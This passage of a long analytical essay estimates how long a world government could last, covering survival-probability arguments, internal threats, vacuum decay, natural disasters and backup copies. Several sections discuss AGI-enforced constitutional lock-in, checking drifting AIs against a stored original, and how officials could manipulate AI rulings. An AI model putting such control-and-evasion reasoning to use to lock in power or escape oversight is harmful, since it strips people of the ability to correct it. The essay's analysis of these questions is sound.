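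Several economists tried to resolve the puzzle. *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Freeman, 2009) reports that Hepburn and Groom concluded Weitzman and Gollier were both right, while Buchholz and Schumacher favoured Gollier's approach because it places the risk in the future. Freeman sides with Weitzman. In his model, the market pays out most in futures where people already have plenty, so an extra dollar does them little good. Gollier's rule values every dollar equally, so it can reject projects that would make people better off.

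The two original opponents, Gollier and Weitzman, then replied together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They weight each payoff by how much an extra dollar would matter to people in the scenario where it arrives. With this correction, both rules give the same discount rate, which declines over time towards the lowest possible value. In the special case where people's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their consumption, Weitzman's original formula needs no correction.

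Gollier's objection was about money and does not affect survival probabilities. If ten out of a hundred equally likely world governments would last forever and the rest would soon collapse, the chance of lasting forever is 10%, and calculating it does not require choosing between present and future values. Applying Gollier's rule here would mean averaging e^(pT), which is one divided by the survival probability and is not a probability. His objection does matter when someone is deciding how much to pay today for a policy whose benefits depend on interest rates over thousands of years.

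### The argument about a billion years

AGB asked the Forum for the best arguments that extinction risk will eventually become extremely low. Some people argue that the future is so uncertain that nobody should be more than 99% confident that humanity will die out within a billion years. AGB suspects that 99% seems like a natural limit only because we express probabilities in percentages, and points out that we can be extremely confident that something won't happen if it requires many things to go right. For example, a fair coin has about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing heads thirty times in a row.

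To apply this to humanity, AGB uses a common rule of thumb for unknown lifetimes: anything has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Civilization is about 10,000 years old, so it has a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000 years. If it does, it has a 50% chance of surviving the 20,000 after that, then the next 40,000, and so on. Reaching a billion years takes between 16 and 17 of these steps, so the chance is about 0.001%. AGB thinks even this is optimistic, because most estimates of current risks put the chance of surviving the next 10,000 years below 50%.

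In reply, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argues that almost anything can be made to look improbable by splitting it into many steps. For humanity to go extinct next year, Alice has to die, and Bob, and billions of other people. But multiplying the probabilities of these deaths as though they were independent would be a mistake, since one catastrophe could kill everyone. Similarly, one fact about a civilization, such as a very stable design, could get it safely through every century. Splitting survival into many steps therefore does not justify extreme odds "without an argument about independence". Christiano gives humanity about an even chance of surviving a billion years even if it never leaves Earth.

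Another commenter, Max Daniel, points out that the coin may not be fair. If even one coin in ten thousand has two heads, the chance of thirty heads from a stranger's coin is about one in ten thousand, not one in a billion.

AGB's multiplication is correct. Each 50% is the chance of surviving the next step given that civilization has survived all the earlier ones, and multiplying such probabilities is valid whether or not the steps are independent. But the 50% figure itself needs an argument, because a civilization that had already lasted 300 million years might have a better than even chance of lasting another 300 million.

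AGB's rule amounts to a yearly hazard of one divided by the civilization's age, a hundred times the hazard in the 0.01/t pattern. Under that rule, a 10,000-year-old civilization has a 0.001% chance of surviving another billion years. If its hazard were 0.01 divided by its age, the chance would be 89%. For an even chance, its probability of surviving each doubling of its age would need to be about 96%.

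AGB's rule already allows for uncertainty about the hazard, since it gives exactly the same curve as the smooth spread of hazards described earlier, with a mean of one in 10,000. But that spread assigns only a 1 in 100,000 probability to hazards below one in a billion. If the hazard is one in a billion or lower, civilization has at least a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. So anyone who accepts a 0.001% chance of lasting that long has to be at least 99.997% sure that the hazard will not stay that low. Christiano's objection is strongest here, because nobody has enough evidence to be that certain. Someone with 10% credence in such a low hazard should give civilization at least a 3.7% chance of lasting a billion years.

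AGB's second argument is that anyone who gives humanity reasonable odds of surviving a billion years must think that the later millennia are extraordinarily safe. The chance of surviving that long is the product of a million chances of surviving a millennium, and if none of these is higher than 99.99%, the product is at most about 4 × 10^(−44). AGB concedes that such extreme confidence could be justified, since having survived 500,000 millennia would be overwhelming evidence that civilization was very safe.

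In the example with 10% credence in a strict singleton, the forecaster gives the order a 99.91% chance of surviving its first millennium. If it lasts ten million years, they give it a 99.99996% chance of surviving the next millennium. They didn't need to be extremely confident about anything at the start, when they gave it a 10% chance of lasting a billion years.

Uncertainty rules out a forecast of almost zero, but it doesn't prove that Christiano's even odds are right. How far above zero the forecast should be depends on how plausible a very safe civilization is. Christiano thinks it is quite plausible. He compares the problem to early doubts about whether a computer could perform trillions of operations without an error that spoiled the result. Each component was unreliable and larger machines had more components, but engineers found designs that worked. He also points out that life has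 survived for billions of years. AGB doubts that people will be willing and able to work on safety consistently over such a long time.

The example of life also shows how much AGB's rule depends on what we apply it to. The rule gives civilization, at 10,000 years old, a 0.001% chance of lasting another billion years. It gives the human species, at 200,000 years old, a 0.02% chance, and life on Earth, at roughly 3.5 billion years old, a 78% chance. Cotton-Barratt argues that civilization belongs with life, because it is the latest in a series of systems that process information and reproduce themselves, and the earlier ones, such as multicellular life, have all persisted. Daniel worries that we may only know about the systems that succeeded, because if other kinds appeared billions of years ago and soon died out, we might never have found a trace of them.

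Whichever comparison fits civilization best, a world government cannot outlast the civilization it governs, and it could easily end much sooner. Cotton-Barratt limits his optimism to civilization "in some meaningful sense" and says it may not extend to particular institutions.

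## Threats from inside, and how they might be held down

A world government with no rivals could still be overthrown by its own generals, split over who should lead it next, or decay until nobody obeyed it. Each danger adds to the yearly chance of collapse, and a defence against one may do little to prevent the others.

### Factions

A world government would have to hold together more kinds of people than any state has before. In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that this diversity makes agreement harder and internal conflict more likely, perhaps even armed rebellion. He thinks the lack of an outside enemy adds to the problem, because groups that don't fear a foreign power are freer to fight each other and to use the government for their own gain. In another Overcoming Bias post, he predicts that a world government may over-reach and promise more than it can deliver.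 But he also says that without outside threats it could more easily preserve itself, even if it did harm. The lack of rivals could therefore raise or lower the yearly chance of collapse, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could stop internal challengers with surveillance, including reliable lie detection, and even with mind control. But even a very good lie detector makes mistakes. If 100 of the world's ten billion people are plotting a coup, and the detector wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about ten million innocent people along with the plotters. The police could retest them all, but a second test only helps if it makes different mistakes, and a plotter who has learned to fool one detector may also fool the next. Some of the police may be plotters themselves.

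In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dictator could prevent rebellion without surveillance. In a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), most new beings would probably be AIs, whose preferences their makers could choose. With enough technology, parents or governments could choose the preferences of human children too. The dictator could then rule over citizens who sincerely supported the regime and were certain never to rebel.

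This defence gives great power to whoever designs the citizens. The designers could make them loyal to the designers instead of to the government. And if a billion citizens have the same design, an argument that turns one of them against the regime may turn all of them.

### Succession

Even a united government has to replace its leaders, and a new leader may not share the old one's aims. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) calls succession the key to how long totalitarian states last. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state that keeps its future leaders away from foreign influences falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it exposes them to those influences, they may lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because there would be no foreign countries. Caplan therefore sees movement towards world government as the great political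 danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem as the great technological danger.

Immortality would be the most direct solution. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

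Copies of an ambitious man might not be loyal to each other. Stalin's copies would share a goal if he wanted communism to win. But if he wanted to rule, each copy would want to rule too, and every office would contain a rival who knew exactly how the leader thought.

An immortal ruler also has much longer to change his mind. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson argues that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a lifetime. If a ruler changed his aims but kept his power, that would be value drift, but if he retired and held elections, the order itself might end.

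MacAskill suggests that people may eventually be able to edit their own minds to prevent such changes. A religious zealot could make himself so certain that no new evidence would weaken his faith, and a ruler could do the same with his political aims. But a ruler who makes himself certain of too much loses the ability to correct his mistakes. If he makes himself certain that his generals are loyal, for example, he will ignore evidence of a coup.

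### Decay

Hanson worries that a world government may "rot", becoming more rigid and less capable with age. His clearest example is software. Programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware, and these changes make parts that were once separate depend on each other. Each further change then takes more work, so the program changes less. Programmers can reorganize the code to make it flexible again for a while, but they almost always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one. Hanson sees the same growth of complexity in legal systems, which reformers occasionally simplify, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. He also sees rot in empires, which consistently rise and then fall.

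His evidence on firms is less worrying for a world government than it first appears. He cites research that older firms grow more slowly, but also research that a firm's yearly chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. If governments aged the way firms do, a world government would become sluggish, but its yearly hazard would stay the same. It would still collapse eventually, but no sooner than the constant-hazard formula predicts.

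Industries with many competing firms keep improving, partly because failing firms close and better ones take their customers. A singleton cannot renew itself this way at the top, because being replaced by another agency would be a collapse. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions very simple and modular, with few parts that depend on each other, but leaves the question open.

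Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different kinds of society in different regions. If one region stagnated, it could copy a more successful one. This would help with schools or tax systems, but there would still be only one army command and one highest court, with no competitor to compare them with if they got worse. Regions independent enough to develop a better army might also go to war.

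In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that world governments of the existing kinds "probably wouldn't last long". He thinks a futarchy might do better. In this system, which he has proposed, people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals. But Hanson fears that culture would keep drifting under such a government, and that humanity would shrink comfortably towards extinction. The government would then collapse without having lost to a rival.

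### Complexity

A government can also collapse because the systems it relies on stop working. David Manheim proposes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. In that case, the yearly chance of collapse would tend to rise.

His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its N components to work. If component i has an independent probability F_i of failing in a given year, the probability that the system fails is

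1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N)

With 100 components that each fail once in a thousand years on average, the system has a 9.5% chance of failing in a given year. With 1,000 such components, the chance is 63%. Many real systems can lose a part and carry on, but Manheim cites more complex models in which connected systems can also fail far more often than their average component.

Farming shows how dependence on shared technology has grown. A family could once run a farm with a blacksmith and some draft animals, and if a horse died, they could borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers. These can fail for every farm at once, and then no neighbour has a working replacement to lend.

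Manheim argues that three further conditions must hold for civilization to collapse. People must be unable to go back to simpler technology. Failures must be rare enough that, before one happens, people build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace. And failures must either spread from one system to another or have a common cause. For example, after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Later research found that 12 to 13% of the studied firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

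The second condition means that a moderate effort to prevent failures can increase the danger. Hospitals keep generators if the power grid fails every year, but if it fails once in five centuries, they may get rid of them, and by the time it fails nobody will remember how to run a hospital without the grid.

Because this can happen without anyone intending harm, Manheim says that neither preventive policing nor making people's motives more alike would reduce the risk. He recommends investing more in technologies that promote resilience. Private firms are likely to spend too little on these, because a firm can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure ruins many others. A world government could require the spending and would have a strong reason to, since it would bear the whole loss.

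But a world government might also prefer to use the same systems everywhere. Manheim notes that extra copies of a program typically add no protection, since they all contain the same faults. Ecosystems are more resilient because several different species can do the same job. A government could imitate them by paying separate teams to design different systems for each essential task. This would cost more and make central control harder, and the teams could still make the same mistake.

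Manheim's hypothesis also depends on technology continuing to develop. MacAskill suggests that society may eventually reach "technological maturity", when it has discovered essentially everything it could. The hazard from complexity could then stop rising, but it would not necessarily fall.

### Selection among the parts

Some internal threats could arise without anyone planning them. Suppose a world government uses a billion maintenance robots that build their own replacements. One robot has a flaw that shifts a little of its time from repairs to building robots, so its line grows 1% faster per generation than the others. After about 2,100 generations, half of all the robots will have the flaw.

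*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an older post on LessWrong, argues that something like this would happen to any lone AI. (The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.) According to the post, the AI would eventually fragment into competing AIs, and whatever goal its makers gave it would be like a pencil balanced on its point, which sooner or later falls over. But a balanced object doesn't have to fall if something corrects it, and engineers can keep a rod upright with a sensor and a motor, as long as the motor reacts faster than the rod falls.

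In the robot example, there is plenty of time to react. If inspectors examine one robot in a million each generation, they will probably find the flaw within about 900 generations, when only about seven robots in a million have it. The government could then destroy the faulty line. Bostrom describes a more general version of this defence, in which a singleton deliberately changes which traits help individuals reproduce. The defence works only if inspectors can recognize the flaw. If the inspectors are themselves machines that build their own replacements, they are subject to selection too.

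*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), another LessWrong post, makes a more careful argument. The writer accepts that an AI with a foolish goal might gain total control and stop everyone else from competing, and calls this the strongest objection to the post's thesis, but argues that such an AI would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model. One commenter argues that the most successful competitors might not be very intelligent. Huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves with few resources and mutate quickly could outcompete clever ones, much as ants have done well.

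These arguments show that staying in power takes constant work, but not that the work must eventually fail. The 2026 post is also mainly about goals. If it is right, an AI that set out to make paperclips would probably come to want something else, but it could still be in charge.

### The case for a near-zero hazard

All these defences need someone to carry them out, and a police force strong enough to stop any coup is also strong enough to stage one. If a second force watches the first, the second becomes the danger. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman address this problem in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022. MacAskill calls it the best discussion of lock-in he knows, and his 2025 essay summarizes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

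1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives this AGI the power to do so. The AGI could run the country itself, or the government could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear. The robots would also look for anyone trying to build disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
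4. The working AGIs learn and change over time, so it regularly reloads the original and has it check that they still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Together, these steps would deal with several of the dangers. The AGI does not die, so no heir has to replace it. A general who wants to stage a coup cannot persuade soldiers to join him if all the soldiers are robots that obey only the constitution. Digital storage can make copying errors extremely rare. Suppose a computer keeps seven copies of the AGI, compares them every day and replaces any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption each day, the chance that four or more become corrupt on the same day is about 3.5 × 10^(−23). The chance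 of this happening at any point in a billion years is about one in 80 billion.

MacAskill thinks a constitution enforced in this way could operate indefinitely, and that digital minds could keep exactly the same values for potentially millions of years. Holden Karnofsky had earlier made a similar claim about societies staying stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he described this claim as a weak point of his own argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

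*AGI and Lock-in* and MacAskill's essay both stop short of claiming that the hazard is zero. *AGI and Lock-in* calls a feature of the world locked in if an event has greatly reduced what was notable uncertainty about how that feature would turn out in the long run. A government could fall after such an event without undoing it, if its successor had similar values. MacAskill says he cares much more about whether values last than about whether a particular regime does. Lock-in doesn't require a singleton, since two countries could build AGIs to enforce a permanent treaty. MacAskill also makes exceptions for outside interference and for rulers who choose to give up power. He isn't confident that any of this will happen, and expects events this century to settle only about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be.

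The first step is also very hard. If the AGI's makers misunderstand their own constitution or fail to give the AGI the right goal, the backups will preserve the mistake perfectly. An AGI with the right goal could also fail to pass it on. Another reader of the 2026 post suggests that an AI could be expert at its own task but overestimate how well it can train simpler systems to follow its goals. The reader says that very capable models are already poor at directing subordinate AIs. This could be fatal if the simpler systems are the army's robots.

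Robots with the same design could also all fail together. Manheim gives the example of Spectre, a group of related security flaws that affected processors across the industry because the processors all used the same general technique to run faster. A flaw like that in a robot army could let one hacker take control of the whole army. The government could use several designs instead, but each extra design might turn out to be disloyal, and the other robots would have to be able to defeat the robots that used it.

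### Exact copies and new questions

In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that although software is immortal, "its values often change, and it consistently rots". But he attributes the rot to programmers changing the software and to changes in the hardware and customers around it. A file that nobody edits stays the same, so under the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, the stored original would remain intact even if the working AGIs rotted. People may still come to read the constitution differently, even if the stored AGI never changes.

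A fixed original also stops small changes from adding up. If each generation learns the constitution only from the generation before, it inherits every earlier misreading and adds its own. If each misreading shifts the meaning by one step in a random direction, then after 10,000 generations the meaning will typically be about 100 steps from where it began. If every generation goes back to the original instead, its reading will be only one step away.

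But the original AGI may not be able to answer new questions. Suppose the constitution gives every person one vote, and twenty thousand years later people can copy their minds. A woman who makes a million copies of herself claims a million votes. The government reloads the original AGI, which has exactly the goals it had on its first day. But nobody thought of this case when they wrote the constitution, so those goals may not contain an answer.

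To give a sensible ruling, the AGI would first need to learn what has changed over twenty thousand years. It may misunderstand the case if the government tells it too little, but learning a great deal may shift its goals, as may have happened to the working AGIs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes a similar point about an AI that wants to make paperclips. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what still counts as a paperclip.

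Whoever briefs the original can also influence its answer. An official could give a thousand fresh copies slightly different accounts of the same dispute and publish only the ruling he wanted. The machine that runs the original is another weak point. Manheim notes that often the only way to run an old program is through an emulator, a newer program that imitates the old machine. The present government would have to build and maintain that emulator, so the original would depend on the people it was supposed to check.

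Exact copying therefore prevents copying errors and slows value drift, but can't stop it completely. Drift can also lead to collapse. If the army and the courts each consult the original and get opposite rulings, both can claim to be enforcing the constitution. If neither gives way, there are two powers at the top. The government could avoid this by deciding in advance that only one copy's rulings count, but then anyone who wanted to take over would try to control that copy.

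### Lowering the hazard and bringing it to zero

Surveillance, backups and resilient infrastructure lower the hazard by making crises rarer or less likely to be fatal, but if they stay at a fixed level, some fixed hazard will remain. Other defences could remove one cause of collapse completely. For example, a ruler who never dies or retires needs no heir, and at technological maturity nobody can invent a new weapon. But the total hazard is zero only if every cause is gone, and none of these defences can remove them all. Even with seven copies, there is still some chance of a fatal copying error.

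An order could more plausibly last forever if its hazard kept falling fast enough. MacAskill calls one way this might happen "lock-in escape velocity". A new world government has secured its power for only ten years, but uses them to make itself very likely to survive another twenty. It uses those twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He thinks it is probably already possible to start this process.

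Lasting a billion years takes 27 of these steps. If the government has a 99% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving all of them is about 76%. If it has a 95% chance at each step, its chance of surviving them all is about 25%. A fixed risk per step makes eventual collapse certain, as does a hazard of 0.01/t, so the government would have to keep making the steps safer to have a good chance of lasting forever.

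Technological maturity makes this harder, because a government that has discovered everything can't find better ways to protect itself. It could still make random copying errors rarer by storing more and more copies of its AGI, but that would not help against a flaw that all the copies share.

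## Threats from outside, and the limits set by physics

Even a government with perfectly loyal citizens can last only as long as the universe can support it. A 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists uses this point to argue against Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It defines an inevitable threat as one that will eventually eliminate an agency whatever the agency does, even if the agency can delay it. A *universal* inevitable threat would do this to every possible agency. The post argues that at least one such threat probably exists, in which case no singleton can prevent every threat to itself.

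### The end of the universe

Most of the post's candidates are ways the universe might end. In a heat death, the universe reaches maximum entropy (complete disorder), and nothing can process information any more, so no agency can think or act. In a Big Rip, space expands faster and faster until it tears everything into particles and radiation. In a Big Crunch, the universe collapses to a point, perhaps followed by a new Big Bang, but nobody from the old universe would survive. Some essential resource might also run out earlier. The last candidate is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at about the speed of light and alter the laws of physics wherever it reached.

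Whether this refutes Bostrom depends on what counts as a threat. If a threat is anything that could end the agency's existence, the post is right, and a single universal, inevitable threat would rule out singletons in the 2006 sense. But Bostrom may have meant threats from rivals. He counts a superintelligent machine as a singleton if no other *entity* could threaten its existence or thwart its plans, and heat death is not an entity. His remark that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" is more open to the objection, because his only condition is that the singleton can prevent internal challenges.

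A threat's effect on a forecast depends on whether it sets a deadline or adds a yearly risk. If the universe became uninhabitable in exactly a trillion years, no order could last forever, but an order's chance of lasting a billion years would be unchanged. Heat death, the Big Rip and the Big Crunch are deadlines of this kind, though nobody knows which of them applies. Vacuum decay could happen in any year, so it would add a yearly risk.

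### How long the vacuum might last

Our vacuum, the state of the quantum fields that fill empty space, may be only a local low point in energy, like a hollow partway up a hillside with a deeper valley below. If so, it is *metastable*, and a tiny bubble of the lower-energy state could form somewhere, grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Whether our vacuum is metastable depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable if this mass is below 171.53 GeV (a unit used for particle masses), give or take 0.42. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 GeV, give or take 0.7. The vacuum therefore looks metastable, but the measurements do not rule out stability. The calculation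 also assumes that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, holds at energies far above those reached in any experiment.

If the vacuum is metastable, it will probably last an extremely long time. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017), in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model*, estimated its lifetime at 10^161 years, and were 95% confident that it was more than 10^65 years. Khoury and Steingasser (2021), in *Gauge hierarchy from electroweak vacuum metastability*, estimated 10^983 years, with a range from about 10^553 to 10^2393.

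Much of the gap between 10^161 and 10^983 comes from different definitions of "lifetime". Andreassen and colleagues defined it as the fourth root of the amount of space-time that contains one bubble on average. Khoury and Steingasser defined it as the time until a bubble has probably formed close enough to reach a given observer. Under this second definition, the decay rate from Andreassen and colleagues gives a lifetime of about 10^613 years, which is within Khoury and Steingasser's range.

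Even if the vacuum had a lifetime of only 10^65 years, the chance of decay in the next billion years would be about 10^(−56). *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* explains that once dark energy dominates the expansion of the universe, the region of space-time from which a bubble could have reached us grows in proportion to time, so the yearly hazard stays constant. Because the hazard would never decline toward zero, no order could last forever, but a forecast for a billion years would hardly change.

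Khoury and Steingasser show that hypothetical particles called right-handed neutrinos could shorten the lifetime to about 10^130 years, which is still far too long to matter here. The physicist Page argues for a much shorter lifetime in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* If the universe kept expanding forever, random fluctuations would eventually produce vastly more observers than evolution has, and nearly all of them would have disordered experiences. Since our experiences are orderly, he concludes that the universe probably decays before this can happen.

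A lifetime of 20 billion years would mean about a 5% chance of decay in the next billion years. Page's argument assumes that we are typical of all observers, which is disputed, and it does not rest on any measured property of a particle. Even so, someone who gives the argument only a 1% chance of being right should put the chance of decay in the next billion years at about one in 2,000.

A technologically advanced civilization might also trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) contacted 105 researchers and received 20 answers. On average, respondents put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6%, but seven gave 10% or less, six gave 50% and seven gave 70% or more.

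Survey respondents also estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, assuming the vacuum is metastable. Eleven people answered 0%, some because they thought the extreme heat of the early universe would already have triggered it. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that unlimited technology could do anything physics allows. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, but the individual answers they describe imply an average of at least 25%. They suspect that some respondents gave low answers for fear of frightening the public about existing particle accelerators.

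A decay that someone triggers is not a universal inevitable threat under the definition on Technically Exists, because that agent could have chosen not to trigger it. But a world government would have to stop everyone in its territory from triggering one for as long as the government lasted. This might be feasible if triggering a decay takes something like a particle accelerator the size of the Sun, as some respondents suggested, because such a machine would be hard to hide. The government could do nothing about a machine built outside its territory.

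### Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars

Natural disasters on Earth are much more frequent than this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates of how often the largest ones occur.

| Event | Average interval |
|---|---|
| Volcanic eruption of over 1,000 cubic kilometres | 17,000 years (an older estimate gives 1.1 million) |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years |
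| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years |

Suppose every asteroid over 5 km, flood basalt, dangerous supernova and dangerous gamma-ray burst would end a world government confined to Earth. Together they would give it a yearly hazard of about one in 4.7 million. It would have an 81% chance of lasting a million years, but only about a 10^(−93) chance of lasting a billion. Asteroids account for nearly four-fifths of this hazard, and they may be the easiest of the four to prevent, since a government could find them early and deflect them. Without asteroids, the hazard would be about one in 21 million, which gives a half-life of 15 million years.

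A government can fall in a disaster that most people survive. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. A world government with long supply chains might do worse. If one in every hundred eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres brought it down, these eruptions alone would give it a one in 1.7 million chance of collapse each year. Human reactions can also make a small disaster worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that someone might mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

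They derived their bounds on the natural extinction rate from the age of our species, so the bounds do not depend on having a complete list of disasters. One objection is that only a surviving species can study its own record, so the record might look safe merely because we were lucky. To test this, they modelled the development of science as a single step that happens by chance. Even if that step is extremely slow on average, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. This is because the lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed science early, and they would look back on a short history.

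The bounds would fail if science always took at least about 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. The fossil record also fits low natural extinction rates, with 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

### Other civilizations

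A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent aliens within reach of Earth, even friendly ones, and no government on Earth could be sure there were none. A telescope shows a star 50,000 light-years away as it was 50,000 years ago, and a civilization could have arisen there since. An attack might also come with very little warning. A fleet that left a star 1,000 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive only about ten years after the light from its departure.

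*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* sets a disputed limit of one sterilizing catastrophe per billion years, which is meant to cover a "hostile space-colonizing robot race" as well. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argues that reasoning from the Earth's formation date works only for catastrophes that are as good at preventing a habitable planet from forming as at destroying one later. Vacuum decay seems to meet this condition. Robots that used up every planet and gas cloud in a region might meet it too, but robots that attacked only inhabited planets would not.

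The proposed limit also covers only dangers whose frequency doesn't depend on human activity. A civilization that spreads to thousands of stars is easier to notice and more likely to enter another civilization's territory, so Earth's quiet past is weak evidence of how often such a civilization would meet rivals.

Still, aliens are not an inevitable threat. There may be none nearby, and the danger might eventually disappear because the accelerating expansion of the universe will carry distant galaxies permanently out of reach. After that, nobody there could reach us either. If a government had by then explored everything still within reach and found no rivals, it would have to worry only about new ones arising inside its territory.

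### Backup copies

A government that cannot prevent a disaster may still survive it by being in more than one place. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) calculates how many copies something needs to have a chance of lasting forever.

Let q be the probability that one copy fails in a given year. If the copies fail independently and the survivors quickly replace any that are lost, the probability that all n copies fail in the same year is q^n. When q is 1%, this is one in 10,000 for two copies and one in a million for three.

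If n stays fixed, so does q^n, and the last copy will eventually be lost. But n can grow with the order's age t. If n = 2 ln t / ln 100, then

q^n = e^(−n ln 100) = e^(−2 ln t) = 1/t²

These hazards have a finite sum, so the order has a chance of lasting forever. The formula equals log₁₀ t, so the order adds one copy each time its age grows tenfold. After a billion years it would have nine copies and a yearly hazard of 10^(−18).

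For a young order, the formula gives too few copies, so a cautious government could start with three, add a fourth in year 10,000, a fifth in year 100,000 and so on. Its chance of ever losing all its copies would be about 1.1%. Upkeep would be modest, because nine copies that each fail about once a century need a replacement about every eleven years. If the government instead added a copy only with each hundredfold increase in the order's age, the hazard would fall as 1/t, and the order would certainly lose all its copies eventually.

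Copies help even more if each one becomes safer with age. A single government whose chance of collapse in year t is 0.01/t is certain to collapse eventually. With two independent copies, each able to replace the other, the chance that both fail in year t would be 0.0001/t². The pair would then have about a 99.98% chance of lasting forever.

Real copies are rarely fully independent. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a case in which some copies always survive or fail together. If half of them do, sixteen copies give the same protection as nine independent ones, so making enough copies is still feasible. Large collections of copies could also attract terrorists, in which case each new copy would add to the danger.

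A common cause that can destroy every copy at once is a bigger problem. If its yearly probability is 10^(−9), the total hazard is about

q^n + 10^(−9)

With five copies, independent failures add only 10^(−10) to the yearly risk, a tenth of what the common cause adds. Further copies cannot bring the total below 10^(−9), so the order's chance of lasting a billion years is again limited to about 37%.

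The figure of 10^(−9) matches the disputed limit on outside catastrophes, but the true risk from nature could be far lower for a government with copies around many stars. A single supernova could not destroy them all, and the risk of vacuum decay is almost negligible by the usual calculations. The government could instead cause all the copies to fail itself, for example by sending them the same faulty update.

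An ACM Queue article on permanent digital records recommends isolating copies in different "failure domains", so that no foreseeable disaster can destroy them all, and comparing them in frequent audits. These recommendations partly conflict, because the copies must communicate to detect and repair damage, and a computer virus or a false order could spread through the same connection.

The system that finds and replaces lost copies can fail too. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest several such systems, with another system above them to replace any that break. They expect that outside events that cause many failures at once will eventually be the main risk.

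Physics also limits the number of copies. A civilization cannot spread faster than light, so the number can grow no faster than the cube of time, and the expansion of the universe eventually stops the growth. This limit is not very important by itself, since a thousand independent copies, each with q = 1%, would all fail in the same year with probability 10^(−2000). Sandberg and Armstrong are more concerned that matter may eventually become too unstable to store information, which would destroy every copy.

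All these calculations are about whether at least one copy exists, not whether the order is still supreme. If a rebel army destroyed eight of a government's nine capitals and ruled everything except the ninth, one copy would remain but the order would have collapsed.

### The cost of distance

A backup copy of a government has to be off the Earth to survive an asteroid strike, and around a distant star to survive a nearby supernova. Even the nearest star is about four light-years away, so a reply to a question sent there would take more than eight years to arrive.

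Local officials therefore have to make most decisions themselves, which gives them the chance to disobey. If a colony 50 light-years away rebels, the news takes 50 years to reach the capital. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 100 years to arrive, so the rebels have 150 years to prepare.

Slow communication alone does not end a singleton. In Bostrom's broad sense of the term, colonies with the same values can be parts of one agency even if they seldom communicate, and each could have its own AI to enforce the common constitution. But if a colony abandons those values and the centre cannot regain control of it, the singleton has ended, because there are now two agencies at the top.

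More copies make it less likely that they will all be destroyed, but more likely that at least one will break away. Suppose each copy fails independently with a probability of 1% a year, and each copy outside the capital has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of becoming permanently independent. Ignoring common causes, the hazard is:

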